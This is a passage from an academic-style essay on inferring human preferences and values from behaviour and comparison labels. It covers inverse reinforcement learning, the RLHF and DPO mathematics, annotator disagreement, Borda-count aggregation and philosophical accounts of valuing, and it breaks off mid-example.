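These results all assume the researcher knows how Alice chooses actions given her rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They use the term "planner" for whatever turns a reward function into a policy, and ask whether a researcher can infer both the planner and the reward function from behaviour.

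Suppose Alice walks to the corner and then turns into the doughnut shop. At least three pairs explain this perfectly:

| Planner | Reward | How to give her more reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the step with the highest reward | 1 for each step she took, 0 for any other | Help her get to the doughnuts |
| Anti-rational: takes the step with the lowest reward | −1 for each step she took, 0 for any other | Keep her away from them |
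| Indifferent: follows a built-in list of steps, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing makes any difference |

The same trick works for any reward function, because each can be paired with a planner that has the behaviour built in. Watching Alice in other situations does not help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the researcher knows what she would do in every state. Asking her does not help either if her answers are part of her behaviour, because an anti-rational speaker who hated doughnuts would say she loved them.

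When several explanations fit the same evidence, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that explains Alice's behaviour contains enough information to compute her policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three pairs in the table are hardly more complex than the policy. The program for the rational pair, for instance, needs only the policy, a rule that turns it into ones and zeros, and an instruction to pick the highest number.

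A more believable explanation might be that Alice wanted to go to the café but gave in to temptation when she smelled the doughnuts. A full version would have to specify how strongly smells affect her, at what distance and in what mood. These details make the program longer, so a preference for simplicity counts against the explanation. Reversing both the planner and the reward in any such explanation also gives another of about the same length that attributes the opposite wishes to her.

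Armstrong and Mindermann prove the part about reversal, assuming a reasonable programming language. (In a contrived language, any explanation can be the shortest.) They only conjecture that believable explanations are more complex, and support this by pointing to the variety of human biases and how much people disagree about what is rational.

Philosophers could object that the anti-rational pair misuses the word "preference". For Dietrich and List, a preference is a state that directs action. If some state of Alice's steers her towards doughnuts in all circumstances, it is a preference for doughnuts, even if a programmer would write it with a minus sign. Hausman's axiom that people choose what they prefer also excludes the pair. The theorem covers only behaviour, so the indifferent planner might be detectable by other means. A mechanism that follows a fixed list presumably works differently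 inside from one that compares places.

This rules out the most perverse explanations but not the ordinary ones. Armstrong and Mindermann remark, about revealed preference, that people who fail to achieve an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail. A chess player who overlooks a winning move did not want a draw. To tell her mistakes from her aims, a researcher has to assume something about what she is likely to want or how she is likely to err. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and argue that people must share some of them, because people often agree about who is being irrational.

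### When the model of behaviour is wrong

In practice, researchers assume a planner and hope it is close enough to how people actually choose. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines how far people can depart from the assumed planner before the inferred rewards are no longer good enough. By its stricter standard, an inferred reward function is good enough if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true one.

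A method that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour has no guarantee if behaviour departs from that assumption at all, even by the weaker standard, which requires only that the same policies come out best. By the stricter standard, a method that assumes logit noise can safely be wrong only about the amount of noise. That error scales all the rewards by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

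A guarantee in this sense must hold for every possible reward function, so a method without one may still do well in ordinary cases. In their 2024 article, Skalse and Abate cite an empirical study by Chan and others, who found that a wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that a more accurate model reduces them. They also cite work by Freedman and others on errors about which options a person has. These errors can be catastrophic. An observer who thought Tony could have eaten at Vesuvio would be making this kind of error.

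### A model of ignorance and temptation

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled agents who can make two kinds of mistake. The agents can have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop is open. They can also discount the future in a way that makes them change their minds, dividing the utility of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures their impatience.

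Suppose k = 1, and Alice passes the doughnut shop after three minutes on her way to the café, which is two minutes further on. A doughnut gives her 8 units of utility at once and −6 a minute later. Lunch at the café gives her 2 at once and 6 a minute later. Without discounting, the café is better, with a total utility of 8 compared with 2 for the doughnut.

| Where she is | Doughnut | Café |
|---|---|---|
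| At home | 8/4 − 6/5 = 0.8 | 2/6 + 6/7 ≈ 1.2 |
| At the doughnut shop's door | 8/1 − 6/2 = 5 | 2/3 + 6/4 ≈ 2.2 |

Alice sets out for the café but ends up eating a doughnut. Evans and colleagues call an agent naive if, like Alice, she doesn't foresee this. A sophisticated agent foresees it and may take a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop. A model that allows only for random noise has to treat both the naive agent's stop at the shop and the sophisticated agent's detour as random errors.

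The program uses a set of walks to calculate the probability of each combination of utilities, beliefs, impatience and noise. In one test, two of the three walks ended at a doughnut shop, and the other ended at the café after a detour. The program calculated a 59 per cent probability that the walker preferred the café, whereas a model that left out temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. Evans and colleagues showed the same walks to 50 people, and 54 per cent judged that the walker preferred the café.

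The two percentages are less comparable than they look, because one is the model's degree of confidence and the other is a share of people, each of whom might have been quite sure. The second figure also has a margin of 7 points either way, so it is compatible with an even split. Still, about half of the judges did not infer a preference from what the walker chose most often, whereas a simple choice method would have.

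Two other experiments tested how people explain single walks. When 120 people had already seen evidence that the walker preferred the café, they rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. People without this background wrote their own explanations, which more often appealed to false beliefs or ordinary preferences. The model also favoured those explanations. This is better evidence that the model reasons roughly as people do, but people's judgments were the only standard available, because the walker was a figure on a diagram and had no actual preferences to check the answers against. Evans and colleagues say that the field needs other standards.

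### Whether a model of mistakes reveals evaluations

Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day and wishes that he didn't. A model could predict his smoking very well and still be wrong about what he values. Their model can at least represent the difference, since it has separate numbers for what he wants and what gets in the way.

But having separate numbers for utilities and impatience does not show that the utilities are a person's evaluations and the impatience a mistake. A rival model could leave out impatience and give Alice a taste for doughnuts that grows as she gets closer to them. With the right numbers, it would predict the same walk. On the choice reading, the two models summarise the same pattern, and no further fact decides between them. On Hausman's account, Alice prefers the doughnut when she is at the door, just as the dieter prefers his second slice of cake.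 The undiscounted utilities in Evans and colleagues' model are therefore not her preferences at that moment, and calling them her real preferences favours what she preferred when she left home over what she prefers at the door. Infante and colleagues found this difficulty in preference purification.

Evidence can make one view of what an agent prefers more plausible. If a sophisticated agent walks an extra ten minutes to stop her later self from choosing the doughnut shop, and is glad of it afterwards, the case that she prefers the café is stronger. A researcher who weighs such evidence is using an evaluative reading of preference. The model doesn't include that reading, and the researcher could have fitted the same numbers without it.

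### From preferences to what lies behind them

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that even successful IRL infers too little about a person's values. In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination because she doesn't want flu. An IRL system might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It would then have learned one of her preferences but not the more basic value that produced it.

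He proposes computing the value of an outcome as its value for its own sake plus the difference it makes to the chances of other things the person cares about. If Miriam values flu at −100 and thinks vaccination cuts her risk from 10 to 4 per cent, vaccination is worth 6 to her, even if she gets nothing from the injection itself. An ordinary utility function includes the 6 but not the reason for it.

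The reason for a preference matters most for outcomes nobody has ever had to choose about. De Font-Reaulx is confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight, though he has never seen the stranger avoid one. He infers it from the stranger's interest in staying unhurt. A machine with data only on people's past choices could not make this inference.

De Font-Reaulx's criticism applies better to how researchers interpret IRL than to the mathematics. A reward function can assign −100 to having flu and nothing to being vaccinated, and the planning model will then give vaccination its value of 6. We can't tell from one injection whether the reward belongs to the vaccine or to staying healthy, but we could learn this from how Miriam acts when her beliefs change. If she hears that this year's vaccine doesn't work and stays at home, the vaccine was probably only a means. De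 Font-Reaulx accepts that reinforcement learning has the tools to represent this, but he objects to the common practice of treating reward as another name for utility.

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) try to recover some of the reasons behind choices. They start with a list of named values, such as efficiency and sustainability. Experts compare options by one value at a time, and their system learns from these comparisons what each value means in practice. It then uses a person's choices to infer how much weight she gives each value.

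In their example, a driver can take a short route through the city, which scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, or a motorway, which scores −2.1 and −1.2. If she gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so she takes the motorway, although it is less efficient. From this one choice, a researcher could infer only that she gives efficiency less than about 2.7 times the weight of sustainability. The weights also depend on the units of the scores, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn, so a weight of 2 does not by itself mean that efficiency matters more to her.

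The method explains a choice in terms that a person would recognise, which a single reward function does not. But Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues choose the list of values and assume that drivers choose rationally by those values, considering anything else only to break ties. If a driver takes the motorway for the view, the method will attribute the choice to concern about fuel. The researchers have tested the method only in simulations, and leave for later work how well it fits real people's decisions.

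## What a comparison label expresses and what a reward model fits

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from things people do for themselves, such as Alice's walk to the café. Chatbot developers more commonly start from comparisons made by people they pay to judge answers to other people's questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these comparisons into scores and trains a chatbot to give answers that score well.

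### From one label to a trained chatbot

OpenAI used this method to train InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. About 40 contractors compared the model's answers to prompts that came mostly from OpenAI's customers (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

Suppose a customer asks how to get red wine out of a wool rug. Answer A recommends cold water and mild soap. Answer B is longer and friendlier, but it recommends bleach, which damages wool. Maya, a labeller, reads her instructions and both answers and marks A as better. (The InstructGPT labellers actually ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers supplies 36 comparisons.)

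The researchers then train a reward model, a language model that outputs a single score r for an answer to a given prompt. They assume the Bradley-Terry model, so the chance that a labeller picks A over B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Training lowers the loss

−log σ(r_A − r_B).

If the reward model scores A one point above B, the loss from Maya's label is 0.31. If it scores A one point below B, the loss is 1.31, and training changes the scores more. Each comparison usually comes from only one labeller, so the reward model has to learn from similar cases how often people would pick A.

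Finally, the chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to the model it started as, because the reward model is less reliable for answers unlike the ones labellers compared. Let π_ref(y|x) be the starting model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, and π(y|x) the trained chatbot's. Training maximises the average of

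r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible chatbot by this standard has

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, and the starting model gives A 20 per cent of the time. If A scores one point more than B and β is 0.5, the trained chatbot gives A 65 per cent of the time.

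Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved this equation for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it disappears from r_A − r_B. Substituting the rest into the loss leaves only the two models' probabilities:

−log σ(β log[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − β log[π(B)/π_ref(B)]).

Direct preference optimization trains the chatbot on this loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In the example, raising A from 20 to 65 per cent is equivalent to putting it one point ahead. The method fits the same Bradley-Terry model to the same labels, so it doesn't change what the labels mean.

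Rafailov and colleagues also show that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to every response's score changes neither the predicted labels nor which chatbot is best. So if advice about a rug scores 5 and a poem about the sea scores 3, in response to different prompts, that doesn't mean the advice is better than the poem.

A label can also come from a language model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the model compares the answers, sometimes by applying written principles that people have chosen. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls this a major new trend because it is cheaper than hiring people and did about as well or better in early studies. He still describes RLHF as the dominant method. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, say that language models increasingly replace human evaluators, but human preferences remain central to safety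 training, personalisation and evaluation. Both papers are academics' accounts of the field, so they don't establish how much any particular laboratory still relies on human labels.

### A choice between labels

On the choice reading, Maya prefers A because she picked it, or would pick it when offered both answers. But she only picked a label, and unlike someone who orders coffee, she doesn't have to use what she picked. She has no stained rug, so if she marks the wrong answer, someone else's rug gets bleached. Her label may depend on whether she wants to do careful work, keep her contract or finish early.

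In InstructGPT's final evaluations, labellers were instructed to decide borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive from an assistant who was trying to help them with the task. Following this instruction, Maya would make a hypothetical choice from the customer's position, but she would still have to guess what the customer wants. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that labellers could misjudge a user's intention and could not see where an answer would be used.

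A defender of the choice reading can describe Maya's disposition more narrowly, as a disposition to mark A given these instructions and this pair of answers. This narrower description is enough for predicting labels. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on labels from four-fifths of their labellers. The models correctly predicted about 72 per cent of those labellers' comparisons and about 70 per cent of the other labellers'. Labellers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, so a reward model could predict Maya's label about as well as a colleague's label could. These figures don't measure what people with stained rugs would choose.

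### Following the guidelines

Maya may also mark A because her instructions favour it. When OpenAI collected labels for training, it told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Suppose a user asks for something dangerous, and one answer complies while the other refuses. A labeller who follows the instructions will favour the answer that complies in training and the refusal in the evaluation, even if her own opinion of the two answers stays the same.

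In such cases, the label expresses compliance. Like Sen's committed person, the labeller may be acting on a rule she would not have chosen.

OpenAI also selected people who were likely to comply. Applicants ranked answers and flagged sensitive text, and the researchers compared these judgements with their own, using 75 per cent agreement as a flexible cut-off. During the project, the researchers answered labellers' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

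Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged some answers partly because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, meaning openness about what one doesn't know. For example, when asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. If they are right, the reward model learned to favour hedging partly because labellers followed the researchers' instructions, whether or not they liked hedging themselves.

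But guidelines leave many labels undecided. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, discusses a study by Buyl and colleagues of whether the stated principles favoured one answer in each comparison. In a large share of cases, the principles conflicted or favoured neither answer, so the annotator had to use her own judgment. Maya can't just follow the rules, for example, if one calls for thoroughness and another for brevity. In the study, annotators sometimes disagreed even when the principles all favoured the same answer.

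### Extension, evidence and authority

Developers also need a reason to change a chatbot because of what Maya marked. Coyne distinguishes three possible reasons:

| Why the label counts | Whom to hire | What disagreement means | Can the developers overrule it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension: she judges as the developers would if they had time | People who judge as the developers do | Usually error | Yes, whenever they disagree |
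| Evidence: her label is a reason to believe something | Experts on the facts, or a sample of the public if the question is what the public thinks | Error about facts, or real variety in opinion | Only if they have better evidence |
| Authority: she belongs to a representative group with standing to decide | A random or representative sample | Different votes | Not just because they disagree |

He classifies InstructGPT as extension because of how OpenAI selected and instructed its labellers. He classifies a 2022 project at Anthropic as evidence because its researchers mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter the workers by agreement. His example of authority is jury learning, which lets developers decide which groups of annotators determine a result, and in what proportions.

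These reasons for acting on labels are connected to what annotators are thinking, though they don't describe it. Labels that follow company guidelines can extend the developers' judgment very well, but they can't also have the authority of an independent public, because the developers chose the annotators and told them how to judge. Coyne warns that a company that presents such labels as the public's decision may seem to have handed off responsibility it still has.

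Coyne also criticises instructions that leave the standard unclear. Under InstructGPT's evaluation instructions, labellers had to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One labeller might apply her own idea of harm, another what she thinks OpenAI wants, and a third what most people would say. Coyne suggests such confusion may partly explain why agreement between annotators is often low.

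The agreement rate can't show whether labellers are making mistakes or sincerely disagree. Suppose each pair has a correct answer, and each labeller independently finds it 84 per cent of the time. Two labellers agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.84² + 0.16², or 73 per cent, of the time. Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but on each pair 84 per cent of labellers sincerely think one answer is better and 16 per cent prefer the other. Two labellers again agree 73 per cent of the time. A developer who wants to extend her own judgment might discard the minority labels in either case, but one who is consulting the public should not discard them when the disagreement is sincere.

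### What a labeller evaluates

On the evaluative reading, Maya marks A because she ranks it higher, but she could be ranking the answers by any of several qualities. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. All three can be consistent and still disagree about the same answers, so asking each of them the same question twice wouldn't reveal that they interpret "helpful" differently.

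Annotators may also judge how well an agent acted instead of what happened to it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) illustrates this with two short clips of a car. In the first, the car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, and in the second, it escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. Most research had assumed that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Under that assumption, they would prefer the first clip, because nothing bad has happened in it yet.

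Their alternative is regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best available behaviour. Let V* be the most total reward an agent can expect from a given position. If the outcomes of actions are certain, then

regret = V*(start) − [reward during the clip + V*(end)].

Suppose a scrape costs 5 and a crash costs 100, and neither car will gain or lose anything else:

| Clip | V* at the start | Reward during the clip | V* at the end | Regret |
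|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding towards the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escaping with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who judges by regret prefers the second clip. Knox and colleagues collected people's comparisons of clips from a simple grid world, and the regret model predicted these comparisons better than the summed-reward model did. The rewards they inferred with the regret model also led to behaviour that better matched people's preferences.

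The regret model assumes that annotators can recognise good behaviour, which is less likely when they lack expertise. Maya could not judge the rug answers this way if she didn't know what bleach does to wool.

Misinterpreting the labels changes what the score means. According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), if people judge by regret and researchers fit a summed-reward model, the fitted score measures how good each action is compared with the best one available. Researchers who treat that score as reward would mistake a measure of how good an action is for escaping a crash for a measure of how desirable it is to be in one.

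For chatbots, it often makes no difference whether preferences are assumed to reflect regret or total reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites a proof that the main method of fine-tuning language models follows from either assumption. In InstructGPT's training, each episode ended after a single answer, and both answers in a comparison started from the same prompt, so regret and total reward rank the answers identically. The rankings can differ if the conversation continues. For example, asking whether a stained rug is wool or synthetic does not remove the stain by itself, but it may be the best first step.

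A judgment about a first step also depends on what the labeller thinks will happen next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated self-driving car. Some participants first watched the car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of new clips of legal driving. In each pair, the car drove faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other.

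Participants who had watched the bad driving favoured the cautious clips more than those who had watched the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the one who had watched the bad driving would have the more cautious average about 65 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

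Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people but analysed only 46 in each group, after checking attention and balancing the groups. They used only answers given with extreme confidence. Participants who had seen the crashes described the car's skills less favourably, which suggests that the video changed their beliefs about it. But seeing a crash might also make people more cautious about driving in general, so the experiment doesn't fully establish that beliefs about this car changed the labels.

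If they did, these labels raise the same problem as Tony's dinner. If we fit a reward model to them as evaluations of driving styles, we would mistake a disagreement about the car for one about what matters.

### Whether annotators had a preference to report

Psychologists have evidence that people construct some preferences while answering, so Maya may have had no ranking of two answers until someone asked her for one. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of this in two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbot answers, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful various prompts are. The researchers compared the ratings that the same annotator gave to two very similar items, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. About 20 per cent of such pairs in PRISM and 36 per cent in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

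One person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 for harm and essentially the same request in different words at 0. But when two PluriHarms prompts meant the same thing, about 71 per cent of the ratings were within 15 points of each other.

To explain the inconsistencies, Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator had given clearly different ratings to the same answer. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, meaning that the annotator had no real opinion to report, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. We can't infer from these figures how common non-attitudes are among labels in general, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent. They also relied on their judgment of whether an item gave anyone a reason to have an opinion.

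In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half did, so inconsistency did not simply average out. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

This shows that the choice of annotators can matter a lot, but it doesn't show that the filtered verdicts are more accurate. Someone who rates almost everything at 95 has little room to be inconsistent, so part of the connection between consistency and severity could come from the scale. The less consistent annotators may also hold a real view that is more permissive on average, in which case removing them excludes that view as well as reducing noise.

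Both datasets contain ratings, so the percentages don't directly apply to comparisons like Maya's. She may reliably prefer soap to bleach without having a stable idea of what deserves 50 points. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and say that nobody yet knows whether their kind of filtering would improve a reward model.

### What pooling does to honest labels

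Even if every labeller has a stable ranking and reports it honestly, the fitted scores may not rank the answers as most labellers do. Suppose 55 per cent of labellers rank three answers A ≻ B ≻ C, and 45 per cent rank them B ≻ C ≻ A. In a direct vote, A beats both B and C by 55 to 45. If researchers collect equally many labels for each pair and fit the Bradley-Terry model, B gets the highest score, about 0.53 points above A, and C scores about 0.99 points below A.

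| Pair | Labellers who pick the first answer | The fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 55% | 37% |
| A or C | 55% | 73% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

No set of scores can fit all three votes exactly, so the model can only approximate them. When its loss is as low as possible, each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. For A, the predicted wins are 37 + 73 and the actual wins are 55 + 55, and both total 110. A higher score raises an answer's predicted wins against every rival, so the answer with the most wins overall must have the highest score. That answer is B, which wins 72.5 per cent of its comparisons, compared with 55 per cent for A and 22.5 per cent for C.

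An answer's average share of wins is called its Borda count, after a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, whatever hidden differences between people or situations lie behind the labels. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a model that can assign any score to any answer.

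B comes first because of its comparisons with C. If the researchers never asked anyone to compare B with C, A would come first, 0.2 points above both. The majority could also put A first if they all falsely said that they preferred C to B. B's share of wins would then fall to 45 per cent and C's would rise to 50, leaving A ahead with 55. Paid labellers may have little reason to lie, but a chatbot's users might.

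B may still be the better answer, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 45 per cent rank A last. Voting theorists disagree about which kind of winner is fairer, but a developer who uses the standard loss has in effect adopted the Borda count, perhaps without knowing it.

People who compare answers may also be given different instructions. In one Anthropic dataset, people judged which answer was more helpful in half of the comparisons and which was less harmful in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher 4 per cent of the time, and one trained only on the helpfulness labels did so 52 per cent of the time. The figure was 25 per cent for a model trained on both sets, with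 nothing to indicate which instruction each label followed.

They reduced this to 13 per cent by training a model to predict a range of scores for each answer and judging the answer by the bottom of its range. An answer that is very helpful but harmful has a wide range, so it gets a low score. The model's accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 per cent.

### Comparisons and ratings

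Comparisons record which option each person prefers, but not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly rather not read about grants for low-income students, while a minority badly need the information. The chatbot learns from the users' comparisons to mention the grants less, even though mentioning them would do more good on average.

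Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. A method can do this when hidden influences act like independent random noise with the same distribution for every option. Labellers' slips might meet that condition, but family income doesn't, because it makes an unusually large difference to the value of one answer.

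If students instead rated how much each answer was worth to them, a standard regression would recover the average rating, and the grants would come out ahead. But averaging treats one student's 9 as equal to another's, a comparison between minds that Jevons thought nobody could make. The ratings would also have to be more consistent than some of those in PRISM. InstructGPT's labellers rated each answer from 1 to 7 and also ranked the answers, and OpenAI trained its reward model on the rankings.

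Asking for a number can also change which option ranks higher, so we can't assume that ratings would only add strength to the order that comparisons reveal. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students put a higher price on bets they had just rejected than on the ones they had chosen.

### What the score estimates

Suppose a reward model scores A one point above B. What this estimates depends on what the labels express:

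| What the labels express | What the gap estimates | What it doesn't tell us |
|---|---|---|
| A choice | How reliably people in the labellers' position would mark A over B | What customers would choose for themselves |
| An evaluation | How often labellers would judge A better, given their beliefs and their idea of "better" | How much better A is, or for whom |
| Compliance | How often labellers would judge that A fits the guidelines better | What they would say under other guidelines |

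These estimates depend on the Bradley-Terry model fitting the labels. When it doesn't, as with the two groups of labellers, a score reflects how an answer did against all the answers it was compared with, and the higher-scoring of two answers can even be the one labellers chose less often when comparing the two.

The training data look the same in all three rows, so a developer needs other evidence to find out which one applies. She could reverse the order of priorities in Maya's guidelines and see whether Maya's labels change. She could tell Maya that bleach damages wool, to see whether an earlier label was based on a false belief. Or she could wait until Maya spills wine on her own rug and see which answer Maya follows.

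## Whether learned preferences are human values

If Maya spills wine on her own rug and follows the answer that recommends soap, a developer has good evidence that she prefers soap to bleach for the job. It would be odd to say that she values soap, since she would happily switch to anything that cleaned as well. But she may value the rug if, for example, her grandmother left it to her and she would refuse to swap it for an identical one from a shop.

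AI researchers often say that methods like RLHF align a system with "human values". To assess that claim, we need to know what valuing something involves beyond preferring it.

### What valuing adds to preferring

Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, sets out an account by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. According to Scheffler, someone who values a thing for its own sake has:

- a belief that it is good, valuable or worthy;
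- a susceptibility to various emotions about it, depending on the context;
- a disposition to experience those emotions as appropriate;
- a disposition to treat certain facts about it as reasons for action.

Maya meets these conditions if she thinks the rug is worth keeping, is upset about the wine, doesn't think her distress is silly, and treats the damage bleach does to wool as a reason to keep bleach off the rug.

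According to a Chinese summary of his *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that to value something is to think one has reasons to take certain positive attitudes towards it and to act in certain ways regarding it. Calling it valuable also implies that other people have reason to value it. Maya can therefore value her rug without thinking that strangers have reason to value it too.

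*Value in Ethics and Economics* (Anderson, 1995) describes valuing as a complex of positive attitudes, with standards for what a person notices, feels, considers, wants and does. Loving parents, for example, are alert to their children's needs and alarmed when they get hurt. Anderson also thinks we value things in different ways, such as loving, respecting or admiring them. A utility function for Maya can assign numbers to a friend and a violinist, but the numbers don't indicate that she loves the friend and admires the violinist.

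These philosophers disagree about whether valuing something requires believing it has worth. Anderson's example is Max, who is absorbed by his own good looks but judges his vanity contemptible. Kubala's is Rafael, who considers professional sport a waste of time but gets caught up in the 2008 European football championship while living in Munich. He follows the matches, feels frustrated when Spain scores against Germany in the final, and thinks his frustration is appropriate, but he would still say that football isn't a worthy pursuit.

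Kubala argues that Rafael values football anyway. A defender of Scheffler could say that Rafael values only the excitement of the tournament, which we could check by seeing whether he still follows football after it ends. She could also say that he has an unstated belief that football is worthwhile. Kubala replies that the only grounds for attributing this belief to him would be his emotions and behaviour. If Kubala is right, we can't find out everything people value by asking them what they think is worthwhile.

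Maya prefers the soap without valuing it. She can also value something without preferring it in the choice at hand. Suppose her daughter needs dental work, and a buyer offers 400 dollars for the rug. Maya prefers to sell it, knowing what she is giving up, but she still values it. She misses it, thinks it is right to miss it, and asks the buyer to keep it out of the sun.

### How close each reading comes

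A person can be disposed to choose something without valuing it. A rug dealer might also refuse 300 dollars and accept 400, because he expects to get 350 from somebody else. We could tell him apart from Maya by offering each of them an identical rug plus 10 dollars for the one they have. The dealer would accept, and Maya would refuse. The right choices can therefore be good evidence of attachment. But Maya's attachment also includes dispositions to worry about the rug and to miss it, which are not dispositions to choose anything.

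Hausman's total evaluation includes Maya's attachment because it affects her choice, but it also includes the dentist's bill and any whim or habit that influences her. If her brother inherited a similar rug, never liked it, and also sold it for 400 dollars, both of them would rank the money above the rug. We couldn't tell from this ranking which of them had given up something they loved. Hausman's current sense of "evaluation" doesn't distinguish them either, since it requires only a ranking that influences choices.

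A judgment that one option is better comes closest to valuing, because Maya can give reasons for it and can discover that it was mistaken. But the judgment doesn't require emotion or attachment. She may judge a rug in a museum finer than her own, and more worth preserving, without caring much what happens to it. Kubala points out that our capacity to value things is limited, while we can in principle judge any number of things valuable. Anderson gives the example of someone who judges a joke funny but is too depressed to laugh.

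### From predictions to values

Suppose an auction site trains a model on thousands of sales, and it correctly predicts that Maya will accept 400 dollars. The company announces that its model has learned what people value. To get from the prediction to the announcement, it needs a further premise at each step:

| What the model has learned | Premise needed to get here from the row above | How the premise could fail |
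|---|---|---|
| To predict choices like those in its data | None, if it passes a fair test on new data | |
| People's dispositions to choose | The pattern also holds in new conditions | Maya sells only when she is short of money |
| Their rankings | Rankings caused the choices, and the model allows correctly for beliefs and mistakes | Maya thought that the rug had moths |
| Their judgments of what is better | The rankings come from those judgments | A pushy buyer wore her down |
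| What they value | They care about things in line with those judgments | Maya judged it better to sell but still loves the rug |
| Human values | Other people value the same things, or the model represents the differences | Another family would never sell an heirloom |

The same steps apply to a reward model that predicts labels, but its developers must also show that the labels express the labellers' own preferences. More data of the same kind can make the predictions more accurate, but it gives little support to the later premises. For example, the auction site could record a million more sales without learning how many of the sellers missed what they had sold.

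A language model may also have learned about values before anyone compares its answers, because its training text includes a great deal of writing about heirlooms, grief and family. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests that such models might approximate the meaning of many evaluative concepts, such as helpfulness. So the model may contain information about people's values even if the company can't infer from its predictions that it has learned those values. The company would need other tests to find out.

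### The case for preferences as the target

Someone can reject this inference and still think AI systems should aim to satisfy people's preferences. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the best-known case for this view in *Human Compatible* (2019). He warns against giving a machine a fixed goal, using the example of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. Russell instead proposes machines that aim to satisfy human preferences, are uncertain at first what those preferences are, and treat people's behaviour as evidence about them.

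The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to ask. Suppose an assistant program reads Maya's mail and sees the offer of 400 dollars. It thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that she wants to sell. If she does, a sale is worth 10 units to her, and if she doesn't, it costs her 20. The expected values are:

- ignoring the offer: 0;
- selling at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1;
- asking first, and selling only if she agrees: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

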